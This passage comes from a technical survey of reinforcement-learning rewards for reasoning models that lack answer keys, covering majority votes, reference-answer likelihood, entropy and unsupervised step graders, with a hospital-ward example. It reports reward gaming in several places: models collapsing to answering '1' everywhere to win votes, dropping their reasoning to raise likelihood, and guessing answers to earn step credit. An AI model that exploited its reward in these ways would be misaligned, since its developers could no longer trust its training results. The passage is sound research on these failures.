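Training on the answer key still worked better than training on votes. On MATH-500 as a whole, training on votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from training on the key. But it raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with the key, so the model mainly learned to give its usual answer at the first attempt.

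Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when the model makes the same error on many questions, or when it trains on the same questions repeatedly until their errors accumulate. The first condition fits the collapse to "1", an error that pushes the model in the same direction on every question. The second may explain some of the damage in TTRL, which trains repeatedly on small test sets. Wilson and colleagues' run, by contrast, lasted 26 steps and used less than a quarter of its 29,000 questions. But repetition can't be the only cause of collapse, because in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment on DAPO, accuracy peaked before the model had seen all 17,398 problems once. Their batches had only 16 questions, so wrong labels were less likely to cancel out.

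The result also depends on what a model has already learned. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested rewards derived from a model's own outputs, as well as noisy labels and very small training sets. Qwen models improved on new mathematics and science questions under these conditions. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs, which are rare in training texts. The models that failed often reached right answers through steps that didn't support them. Training a Llama model on written-out reasoning beforehand enabled it to improve too. This is discouraging for open-ended work, because developers there would most want a substitute for the answer key in subjects the model knows poorly.

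### Keeping the vote from drifting

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of questions with known answers. This avoids collapse but still requires an answer key for those questions.

A developer could instead take the votes once, before training, and keep those labels. Answering "1" to everything would then earn little reward, because the labels would still differ between questions. But the model learns less from old labels. After 20 steps of training, Wilson and colleagues relabelled their model's solutions with the untrained model's votes. The old votes were nearly as accurate as the current ones (right on 33% of questions versus 35%), but produced only 63% of the update that the answer key would have given, compared with 98% for the current votes.

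Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, propose a compromise in which the votes come from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. In another version, votes on a paraphrased question supply the labels for the original, and vice versa. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on mathematics problems, scored 79.8% on MATH-500 with ordinary votes, 80.8% with the teacher, 81.2% with paraphrases and 82.6% with the answer key. On the harder problems of the 2024 AIME, both versions did slightly worse than ordinary votes. Paraphrases can expose an answer that depends on incidental wording, but not a general misconception, such as a wrong method for counting fence posts, because the model would probably make the same mistake on both questions.

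*Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the voting but applies the resulting reward only to the reasoning, not to the final answer, so training can't directly make "1" more likely. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on the answer key.

Other methods give divided votes less influence. Under GRPO, each solution that gives the most common answer gets more weight when fewer solutions agree on it. If a fraction *f* of the solutions earn the reward, each of them receives a weight of √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is 2 when 20% agree and 0.5 when 80% do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards an answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. Lin and colleagues reduce the reward while the winning answer keeps changing, and give a small reward to other answers that receive at least a quarter of the votes. Their method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks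 from 42.3% to 45.5%. Such rules can protect a right answer when the vote is close, but *What If Consensus Lies?* would still reward a wrong answer that wins easily.

### Evidence from outside the vote

Running a program can provide information that the votes don't contain. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model translate each solution into a short Python program. A solution gets extra votes if the program's output matches its answer. This raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points over ordinary TTRL, depending on the model.

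A program reliably catches slips in calculation. It helps less when the method is wrong, because a program that faithfully translates "100 ÷ 10" also outputs 10. In the ward analysis, a program could confirm that recorded infections doubled, but it couldn't determine why without data that distinguish the possible causes.

### Agreement along the way

Instead of comparing only final answers, a grader can look for agreement within the reasoning. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, were concerned that a model could fool a majority vote by answering "0" to every problem. Their method, CoVo, collects the final answers that different solutions reach and measures how likely the model finds each one after every step of a given solution. It then calculates two quantities:

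- *Consistency* is the share of these points at which the solution's own final answer is the likeliest.
- *Volatility* is how far into the solution another answer last seemed likelier.

In the CoVo paper's tests, right solutions tended to reach their final answer early and stay with it, while wrong ones kept shifting between answers for longer. CoVo therefore rewards high consistency and low volatility, and adds a bonus for unusual reasoning to keep the solutions varied. A Llama model trained this way solved 51.2% of the problems in MATH-500, about the same as the 51.8% it reached when trained on the answer key.

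The pattern may be useful on average, but it favours committing to an answer early, whether or not that answer is right. The ward analyst's suspicion of the catheter supplier would lower her consistency, because her prefix would briefly make the supplier the most likely answer. A trace that named the supplier as the cause throughout could get a perfect score.

Intermediate results can also serve as a standard. In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to mathematics problems from five strong models and kept only those with correct answers. A language model then extracted the conclusions these solutions shared, such as an intermediate equation. The resulting dataset covers 5,577 problems, with an average of 6.8 shared conclusions each. During training, a new solution earns credit for each of these conclusions it contains, so one that fails only at the last step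 still gets a partial reward.

The shared conclusions only moderately predicted whether a solution was right. When a right and a wrong solution by the same model were paired at random, the right one contained more of these conclusions in 63 to 77% of cases, depending on the model and counting ties as half. A wrong solution can get many intermediate results right, and a right solution may take an unusual route that skips them.

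More importantly, Yan and colleagues needed the answer key to decide which solutions to keep. Without this filter, the shared conclusions would include common mistakes. In the fence example, the largest group of solutions would divide 100 by 10 to get the number of posts, and a new solution would earn credit for repeating that mistake.

### What is a majority of free-form answers?

Nearly all this evidence comes from math problems with the answers hidden, where two answers either match or don't. Explanations of the rise in infections would almost never match word for word, so each might receive only one vote.

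One remedy is to group answers by meaning and count the largest group as the majority. Zhang and colleagues compare their method, CoVo, with an earlier one, EMPO, which they describe as basing its reward on such groups. The comparison uses benchmarks with short, checkable answers, so it doesn't show how well grouping works for explanations or reports. Grouping also requires deciding when two answers mean the same thing, and if a judge does this, its mistakes affect the vote.

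Even a perfect judge of meaning would need a rule for which differences between answers matter. Suppose that of ten explanations for the rise, four give better detection alone, three give staffing alone and three give both. If the judge compares whole explanations, better detection alone wins with four votes. If each cause is voted on separately, better detection gets seven votes and staffing gets six, so the majority answer is that both contributed, even though only three of the ten explanations gave both. A step that introduces staffing as a second cause would lead away from the first pseudo-answer and towards the second.

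At least one explanation of the rise may be true. A clinical note has many acceptable versions, and the largest group would contain the most typical notes, which may not be the ones physicians prefer. If the hospital asked whether the extra swab testing was worthwhile, the majority answer would reflect only the model's usual preference.

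## Can the likelihood of a reference answer measure a step's progress?

Even when no two free-form answers match, someone may have written one good answer, such as a physician's note on a patient visit. A developer can then measure how likely the policy is to write that reference answer, word for word, after each step of its reasoning. A step counts as progress if it makes the reference answer more likely. The method needs no checker or judge to decide whether the policy's own answers are right, but it does need a reference answer, which the hospital didn't have when it asked about the ward.

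### Measuring a step in bits

Let *h* be the prefix before a step *s*, and *r* the reference answer. The step's gain is

gain(*s*) = log₂ *p*(*r* | *h*, *s*) − log₂ *p*(*r* | *h*)

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer finds *p* by feeding the model the prefix followed by the reference answer and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This takes one pass through the model and no rollouts. A step scores 1 bit if it doubles the likelihood and −1 bit if it halves it.

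Suppose a later investigation concluded that the rise in infections was mostly due to better detection, and the hospital used that conclusion as the reference answer. The likelihoods might then change as follows.

| Prefix ends after | Likelihood of the reference answer | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, which confirms the rise | 0.10 | |
| Step 2, which suspects the supplier | 0.05 | −1 bit |
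| Step 3, which drops the supplier | 0.40 | +3 bits |
| Step 4, which notices the change in testing | 0.80 | +1 bit |

The analyst's false hypothesis in step 2 lowers the log-likelihood of the reference answer by 1 bit, and refuting it in step 3 raises it by 3. Step 3 gains more than step 2 lost because a rise on both wards also points to a shared cause, such as testing. How much credit a refuted hypothesis deserves is a separate question. The gains over the whole trace sum to 3 bits, an eightfold increase in likelihood, and the total would be the same however the trace was divided into steps.

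This likelihood measures what the model would answer immediately, so it differs from the prefix value. A step that sets up a long calculation can greatly improve the chance of eventual success while the model still can't state the result. *PRInTS* (2025), which grades the steps of agents that search for information, also uses the term "information gain", but estimates it from the accuracy of rollouts. Its version therefore measures progress in the earlier sense and requires an answer checker.

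### Information a model can use

In Shannon's information theory, the steps of a calculation add no information about the result, since the question already determines it. *V-information*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how much information a given family of models, *V*, can use. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a model without the key can't use any of it. Reasoning can therefore add V-information by putting what the question implies into a form the model can use to predict the answer.

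Formally, the V-information that *X* provides about *Y* is the reduction in uncertainty about *Y* for models in the family:

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y* | ∅) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*_V is the uncertainty that remains when the models are given *X*, or nothing (∅). The pointwise version applies to a single case, and the conditional version holds some earlier text fixed. Combining the two, with the earlier steps as the fixed text, gives the gain defined above.

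*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to evaluate reasoning, not to train models. It measured how much each step raised the likelihood of the trace's own final answer, right or wrong, and rated the trace by the step with the smallest gain. It tested validity separately, with models that detect entailment and contradiction. In tests that inserted irrelevant sentences into sound reasoning, the smallest-gain rating correlated at 0.67 with the presence of the flaw, compared with 0.54 for the best earlier method. It did worse than the best earlier method at detecting steps repeated word for word (0.66 against 0.83).

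*IG-Search* (2026) measures gains towards a reference answer for models that search for documents. It compares the answer's log-probability after the model reads the retrieved documents with the average after it reads random ones. The paper points out that this differs from Shannon's information gain, which averages over possible answers. The gain towards one particular answer can be negative.

### Rewarding whole traces

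In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning, then VeriFree replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer and uses the probability of that answer as the reward for the whole trace. If only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the average reward from an answer checker. For example, if the reference answer has a probability of 0.3 after the reasoning, a checker would give 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which removes one source of noise from training.

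VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer after its reasoning, but gives this training less weight when the answer is unlikely given that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning concludes that 7 apples remain, but the correct answer is 6. Without the weighting, the policy would learn to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 59.8% to 67.2% after it was trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, using the likelihood of the reference answer as the reward. It scored 65.9% when the training instead used a trained verifier model to compare its answers with the reference answers. But Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens.

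Multiplying token probabilities works badly for longer answers, because one unlikely token can dominate the product. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product increases fivefold, although the model may only have become more likely to use a synonym. The average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the average token probability, subtracts the average obtained without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero.

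To test the reward itself, Yu and colleagues had people label eight answers to each of 100 questions. On questions outside mathematics, a matching program separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A trained verifier model reached 0.69. The average token probability did better than both, even when a model with 0.5 billion parameters calculated it.

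Training with RLPR brought Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a method with a trained verifier and 49.4% for VeriFree in Yu and colleagues' own run. When they replaced the average of the token probabilities with their product in RLPR, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the word that matters. Suppose a 20-token reference answer says the rise was *not* due to staffing, and every token has a probability of 0.95 except "not", which has 0.05. If "not" also had 0.95, the average would rise only from 0.905 to 0.95, but the product would rise by a factor of 19, or 4.2 bits.

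### Rewarding individual steps

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from answers to reasoning. It compares the policy's attempts with a model solution, called a gold chain, as follows.

1. The policy sees the question and the reference answer and writes several candidate solutions.
2. The method keeps the well-formed candidate whose reasoning makes the reference answer most likely. This is the gold chain.
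3. The policy attempts the question without seeing the answer, and the method cuts each attempt into steps of equal length.
4. After each step except the last, it measures how much the prefix raises the log-probability of the rest of the gold chain, compared with a masked version of the same prefix. It tries different starting points in the gold chain and keeps the largest increase.
5. The last step's score is the log-probability of the reference answer.
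6. A weighted average of these scores, with more weight on later steps, gives the *path-faithfulness reward* for the whole attempt.

"Faithfulness" here means agreement with the gold chain. Each score reflects the whole prefix, although Zhong and colleagues attribute it to the latest step. The same kind of comparison, applied to the ward likelihoods with 0.10 as the baseline, would give −1, +2 and +3 bits. A fifth step that left the likelihood unchanged would also get +3, even though its gain over the previous prefix would be zero.

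The experiments tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with questions whose answers had at most 50 characters. Accuracy is the average verdict of three language models.

| Training | DROP (reading comprehension) | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 21.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 68.4% | 22.4% |
| VeriFree | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| RLPR | 67.6% | 22.9% |
| P2S | 70.7% | 24.3% |

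Removing the path-faithfulness reward lowered accuracy on DROP by 2.3 percentage points, to 68.4%. Accuracy was even lower when the reward was kept but used a randomly chosen gold chain (66.2%) or equal weights for all steps (68.0%). The benefit therefore depends on choosing the right gold chain and giving more weight to later steps.

The selection rule may pick a candidate that simply asserts the answer over one with a good argument, because asserting the answer makes it very likely. P2S uses the path-faithfulness reward only when every attempt at a question fails. If any attempt succeeds, the reward depends only on outcomes, so the full method still needs some way to recognise a correct answer.

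*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the definition at the start of this section. It measures the reference answer's log-likelihood after every step, divided by the answer's length, and rewards a step only for the amount by which it exceeds the previous high. In the ward example, step 2 would earn nothing, step 3 would earn 2 bits for raising the likelihood from its old high of 0.10 to 0.40, and step 4 would earn 1 bit. This rule prevents a policy from earning extra reward by lowering the likelihood and then restoring it. The extra measurements lengthened training by only about 7%.

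The table shows average accuracy on four text benchmarks for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 60.1% |
| Likelihood after the whole trace | 60.5% |
| New highs only | 63.0% |
| Right final answers | 63.9% |
| Full method, including new highs and right answers | 65.1% |

Used alone, the step reward did slightly worse than an ordinary reward for right answers, but adding it to that reward improved results. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The full method also trained the policy to imitate its own correct solutions, although removing this part lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

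Wang and colleagues attribute their reward's advantage over the whole-trace likelihood to identifying where progress occurs. But their standard method adds up a trace's gains, compares the total with the totals for other attempts, and applies the result to all of the reasoning. The total is the highest likelihood reached minus the starting likelihood, and the starting likelihood is the same for every attempt at a question. In effect, the reward differs from the whole-trace likelihood by using the highest value instead of the last. When they distributed the reward among individual steps, average accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 64.9% for the matching version that didn't distribute it.

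### Long reference answers

The reference answers in most of these experiments are a number, a name or a short phrase. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) also tested long answers in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematical proofs and on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with written answers.

Rewarding the probability of the whole answer, as VeriFree does, generally failed to improve the models. At the likelihoods reported for proofs, a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, so all attempts receive practically the same reward. Rewarding the log-probability avoids this problem. It made the reference answers as likely as supervised fine-tuning did, even though fine-tuning trained the model to write those answers directly, with no reasoning.

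However, the models achieved this by ceasing to reason. On proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Before training, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less likely, so the policy was immediately rewarded for writing less. Kwiatkowski and colleagues could keep the reasoning long by penalising short traces, but the results got worse. The reasoning also stayed long when the models were first taught to write answers after reasoning, but they then only matched supervised fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier team, training about ten times longer with a related reward, eventually surpassed supervised fine-tuning.

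One possible explanation is that the model can reason internally while writing a long answer. The way likelihood is measured may also contribute. When the model predicts the tenth line of a proof, it has already seen the first nine lines of the reference proof, so its own reasoning adds little.

Yang and colleagues describe Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to reference tokens whose probabilities vary most between rollouts, to try to pick out the tokens that depend on the reasoning. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, which used short answers, the method scored 66.7% on DROP, slightly below RLPR.

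Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured success on proofs and instructions by the likelihood of the reference answers. Their results therefore show only whether the models became better at predicting those answers, not whether they wrote better proofs or gave better advice.

### When likelihood misleads

A policy can raise the likelihood by stating the answer without supporting it. If the analyst's first step had been "the rise is mostly better detection", the likelihood might have risen from 0.10 to 0.95, a gain of 3.2 bits. That is more than the total gain from her whole investigation. The policy doesn't see the reference answer while it reasons, so it would have to guess the answer.

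Whether a reward encourages guessing depends on how it measures changes in likelihood. Suppose the reference answer starts with a likelihood of 0.1, and a guess is right 10% of the time. A right guess raises the likelihood to 0.95, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.005. The average change in log-likelihood is −3.6 bits, so a log-likelihood reward, such as the one in *GeneralThinker* (2026), discourages guessing. The average change in probability is almost zero. If the reward counts only increases in log-likelihood above the previous high, the average is +0.3 bits, and a policy could earn more reward by asserting one candidate after another until it reaches the right one. Wang and colleagues' additional reward for correct final answers discourages this, but it requires an answer checker. They acknowledge that an invalid step can earn credit if it makes the reference answer more likely.

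The score also depends on wording. Suppose the reference answer is "improved ascertainment", and the analyst's reasoning leads the model to answer "better detection" with probability 0.80 and "improved ascertainment" with probability 0.02. She has found the right explanation but scores poorly because she didn't use the investigators' vocabulary. A trace with a weaker argument could score higher if it used the word "ascertainment" early.

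A developer can list several accepted wordings. Wang and colleagues use the highest likelihood among them as their score, which would be 0.80 here. *IG-Search* averages the log-probabilities, which would give the equivalent of 0.13. That average would be higher if the same total probability were split equally between the two phrases. Adding the probabilities would give 0.82, the chance that the model writes one of the accepted answers. In a small test with mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that including equivalent answers improved VeriFree slightly.

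Listing alternative wordings of the reference answer doesn't help when acceptable answers differ in substance, as good clinical notes can, because a step towards a different good answer makes the reference less likely. DARL, a method described by Yang and colleagues, adds a reward for variety among answers consistent with the reference, but a good answer that departs from it would still score poorly.

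The method also penalises an answer that is better than the reference. Suppose the analyst then discovered that a third of the additional infections were real and due to understaffing. If this lowered the likelihood of "mostly better detection" from 0.80 to 0.20, the method would score her discovery at −2 bits. A grader using an answer key with the same flaw would also reject her conclusion, but a judge who read her evidence might accept it.

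Finally, the gains depend on the model that calculates them. A model with strong but false assumptions about hospitals might treat increased testing as evidence that the ward had more staff, and assign an even higher probability to staffing as the cause of the rise. The analyst's fourth step would then lose bits even though it is sound. Logarithms can also make tiny changes in probability look important. Raising the likelihood from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 10 bits, over three times the gain from the whole ward analysis, although the model would still almost never give the reference answer. If a model already gives the reference answer with probability 0.99, no step can gain more than 0.015 bits.

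### Confidence without a reference answer

Some methods need no reference answer and reward the policy for becoming more certain. They could be applied to the ward question as the hospital originally asked it. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. A step earns a reward if it reduces entropy or, in a related version, if it raises the probability of the model's most likely answer.

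Suppose the model initially assigns equal probability to four explanations, of which detection is the correct one. One step gives good evidence for detection, while another asserts without evidence that the supplier is to blame.

| | Detection | Supplier | Staffing | Chance | Entropy | Gain towards detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 bits | |
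| After good evidence for detection | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.24 bits | +1.96 bits |
| After insisting on the supplier | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.24 bits | −4.64 bits |

Both steps reduce entropy by 1.76 bits and raise the probability of the most likely explanation to 97%. Any measure that depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are will give both steps the same score, because swapping the probabilities of two explanations doesn't change it. A reference answer distinguishes the steps by specifying which explanation should have become more likely.

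Rewarding certainty penalises a step that reopens the question, as does taking a new vote at each prefix. If the model had settled on the supplier, a step with evidence that made all four explanations equally likely again would lose 1.76 bits if scored by certainty, but gain 4.64 bits if scored by the likelihood of the reference answer.

Prasad and colleagues' measure has a similar limitation because it gives higher scores to steps that support the trace's own answer. This is one reason to keep their separate tests of validity.

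Rewarding confidence can still improve accuracy when the model's most likely answer is usually right, as with majority votes. Yu and colleagues cite work in which reducing entropy improved reasoning, though only in certain model families, and warn that it may restrict exploration. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model rewarding itself can only sharpen its existing knowledge. The model becomes more likely to give answers it could already reach, but gains no new information about which are true.

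## Can a model judge steps directly, without any outcome?

A developer without an answer key can ignore the outcome and ask a model whether each step is correct. One step seems easier to check than a conclusion. The hospital can't tell whether better detection explains the rise in infections, but a careful reader can spot the unsupported doubling in step 5 of the analysis. If this holds generally, a developer could trust a judge on steps even where its verdicts on outcomes are unreliable. Two recent methods train graders on step judgments alone. Their developers tested both on mathematics problems with known answers but withheld those answers from the judge.

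### Voting on each step

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one model check the same solution many times. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to sample eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then supplied the labels.

1. The larger model reads the problem and a solution, but not the answer. It explains and gives a verdict on each step, then on the whole solution.
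2. It repeats this until there are 16 independent verifications.
3. The majority verdict on each step becomes that step's label.
4. One verification that matches the majority on every step, chosen at random, becomes the training example.

They also tried voting only on the overall verdict, and a method called *meta-critique* that uses less compute. In meta-critique, the model criticises a single verification and merges the criticism into a corrected version. For comparison, they let the model see the reference answer while checking. Each method produced about 63,000 examples, which they used to train two graders, one that outputs only verdicts and one that explains each verdict before giving it. The table shows average F1 on ProcessBench.

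| Source of labels | Verdicts only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the overall verdict, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verification with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

To check the labels, Rahman and colleagues graded 788 steps from 75 solutions without looking at the model's verdicts. The majority vote matched their grades on 89% of the steps, and a single verification matched them on 76%.

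A stronger verifier explains only part of the result. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the solutions, verified them and served as the starting point for the grader, step votes still gave an F1 of 65.1, compared with 61.8 for single verifications. None of these graders is especially good at finding errors by current standards, since o1-mini did much better in 2024 when simply asked to find them, so the experiment is more useful for comparing sources of labels.

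### Why the reference answer didn't help more

Rahman and colleagues argue that a verifier that sees the answer judges the steps by the outcome, approving flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejecting sound ones when it is wrong. In the earlier example of adding the odd numbers from 1 to 199, a verifier that knows the total is 10,000 might overlook the false claim that any hundred numbers average 100. If a solver instead added 99 numbers correctly and made a mistake on the last, the verifier would know the total was wrong and might blame an earlier step.

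This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't show that the reference answer made the labels worse. Using the answer scored higher than a single verification without it, by 2.5 points for one grader and 3.4 for the other. It did slightly worse only than voting, which used 16 verifications, while the reference-guided method probably used one, since its description mentions no voting. The paper reports no test that combined voting with the reference answer.

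### Scoring the position of the first error

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes uPRM, a method that places marks between the steps and measures the probability a model assigns to them, rather than asking the model to write a verification.

To score the hypothesis that the first error is in step *j*, they put a "+" after every earlier step and a "−" after step *j*, where the text ends. Let *p*ₜ⁺ and *p*ₜ⁻ be the probabilities that the model gives to the two marks after step *t*, rescaled to add up to 1. The score is

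*S*(*j*) = log *p*ⱼ⁻ + Σₜ₍ₜ<ⱼ₎ log *p*ₜ⁺

For the hypothesis that there is no error, every step gets a "+" and the first term disappears.

Suppose a solution to the odd-number problem has three steps: there are 100 numbers, any 100 numbers average 100, and the total is 10,000. The model might give "+" a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.3 after the second and 0.8 after the third.

| First error | Marks | Probability of the marks |
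|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054 |
| None | + + + | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216 |

The score is the logarithm of the last column, so the method would place the error in step 2.

Gadetsky and colleagues improve on this by scoring about 13 traces together. They join the marked traces into one long text, so that the model sees the earlier traces and their marks when it assesses the next one. The joint score is the average over all *N* traces:

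*S*(*j*₁, …, *j*_N) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *S*(*j*ₙ | earlier traces and their marks)

Correct marks on some traces are meant to help the model predict correct marks on others. But marks can also be predictable for reasons unrelated to the steps. If the first twelve traces all have a "−" after their first step, the model will predict one in the thirteenth. Marking every trace as faulty from the first step therefore gets a high score, and so does marking every trace as sound. To prevent this, the method subtracts a penalty when these two kinds of label make up more than 75% of a batch, giving longer traces more weight. This correction assumes that a substantial share of traces go wrong after the first step. In a field where nearly all traces were sound, it would favour labels that marked errors where there were none.

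The final grader is an adapted copy of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It reads each trace separately and outputs a probability distribution *p*ₙ over the possible positions of the first error. Training maximises

E[*S*(*j*₁, …, *j*_N)] + (*γ*/*N*) Σₙ *H*(*p*ₙ)

where the positions *j*ₙ are drawn from the grader's own distributions and *H* is entropy. The second term keeps the grader from becoming certain too early. With *γ* = 1 it was nearly certain of its predictions by step 400 of training, and with *γ* = 9 it hardly distinguished between positions, so they used 3.

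They trained on the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels. Lightman and colleagues had used an answer key to choose these solutions, and this selection probably helped supply the mix of sound and faulty traces that the correction assumes.

uPRM's average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, compared with 37 when the original model scored each trace on its own. The gains were largest on the two hardest problem sets. However, Rahman and colleagues list an F1 of 52.2 for the same Qwen model when prompted to criticise the solutions in words. The prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that uPRM improved on a weak way of using the model without surpassing a better one.

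In best-of-8 selection, uPRM, which uses no labels, chose a right answer 60.1% of the time, and a grader trained in the usual way on PRM800K's human labels did so 60.0% of the time. Eight other graders scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including the Math-Shepherd grader, which has an F1 of only 31.5 on ProcessBench. As in the Alibaba experiments, best-of-8 is a poor measure of how well a grader judges steps.

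### Is a step easier to judge than a conclusion?

Dividing a solution into steps does not seem to make it much easier to judge. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, voting on steps beat voting on the whole solution by less than one point of F1. They also used three graders to reward a policy in reinforcement learning, and most of the gain over judging only the final answer came from having the grader explain its verdicts. The policy's accuracy on three benchmarks was 33.5% with a grader that judged only the final answer, 34.0% with one that gave a bare verdict on each step, and 41.1% with one that explained its verdict on each step.

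Steps also tend to be harder to judge when the question is harder. uPRM found the first error in 44% of faulty grade-school solutions and 34% of faulty solutions to Omni-MATH's Olympiad-level problems. It accepted 89% of sound solutions in the first set but only 48% in the second. The F1 of the grader trained on step votes fell less, from 72.0 to 65.7.

Some steps are as hard to judge as the conclusion because they contain most of the inference. To decide whether step 6 of the ward analysis is justified, a judge must weigh better detection against every other likely cause, and that was the original question. Step 4 is simple, but a judge can't confirm that swab testing changed without laboratory records, which the trace doesn't contain.

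Evidence from outside mathematics is not encouraging. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) graded single sentences in answers to everyday questions from users of a Tencent search engine. Their grader first checks whether a sentence agrees with the supplied documents, then reasons about whether it is true. These two judgments can differ. For example, if a document gives 1949 as the year the novel *1984* was published, an answer may wrongly give that as the year Orwell wrote it.

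Ma and colleagues trained the grader on labels from human annotators, who could search the web. Its F1 on incorrect sentences was still only 0.345. Unlike the ProcessBench score, this F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that were incorrect with the share of incorrect sentences that the grader flagged. About 12% of the test sentences were incorrect, so flagging every sentence would score about 0.22. A grader trained only on whole-answer scores reached 0.256, and one trained on sentence verdicts without the intermediate reasoning reached 0.319. Judging sentences helped, but many of the false ones contained nothing that the grader could recognise as false.

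Even a judge that is good at single steps must get every step right to label a whole solution correctly. The solutions that Rahman and colleagues labelled by hand averaged 10.5 steps. If the majority vote is wrong on 11% of steps, and the errors occur at random, only 31% of ten-step solutions will have every label right. The true share is probably higher because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult solutions. To label nine out of ten ten-step solutions without a mistake, the judge would need to be right on about 99% of steps.

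### Mistakes that samples and models share

If each of the 16 verifications were right on 76% of steps and they made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. The measured accuracy is 89%, so most verifications disagreed with the human label on roughly one step in ten. Some of those labels may be wrong. On the other steps, the model tends to reach the wrong verdict, so more samples won't help, as with votes on final answers.

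Different models make somewhat different mistakes, especially when they come from different families, but their errors are still far from independent. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured the correlation between errors on final answers, where 0 means that two sets of errors are unrelated and 1 means that they coincide. The correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families.

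Liu used a panel of four models to choose among twelve solutions that one of them had written. Each panel member solved the problem without seeing the candidates, and the panel's most common answer determined the choice. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, this method selected a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the twelve candidates and 30.0% when the model scored its own candidates. The self-scoring result is a reason for caution about methods in which a model judges its own work, although scoring a whole solution differs from checking each step.

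Liu's panel doesn't judge steps, and it works only when final answers can be matched. A panel that voted on steps could be used for the ward question, but its members would all read the same text, so one persuasive sentence might mislead them all. Models that solve a problem separately don't share that influence.

Unanimity is stronger evidence of correctness in some subjects than in others. The panel's four models all agreed on a wrong answer for none of the AIME problems, 3.0% of graduate-level science questions and 4.0% of OlympiadBench problems. When they all agreed on a science question, they were right only 77% of the time. The mistakes included conventions that every model had applied, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. The models made these shared errors even though they could not read one another's answers.

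### Errors of omission

A trace can mislead without containing a wrong step. Suppose the ward analyst had overlooked a staffing change that caused most of the rise. The trace would contain no sentence about staffing for a judge to mark wrong. The judge could still reject step 6, but only if it generated another possible cause itself. If the analyst had ended with the more cautious "better detection could explain much of the rise", the judge might mark every step correct.

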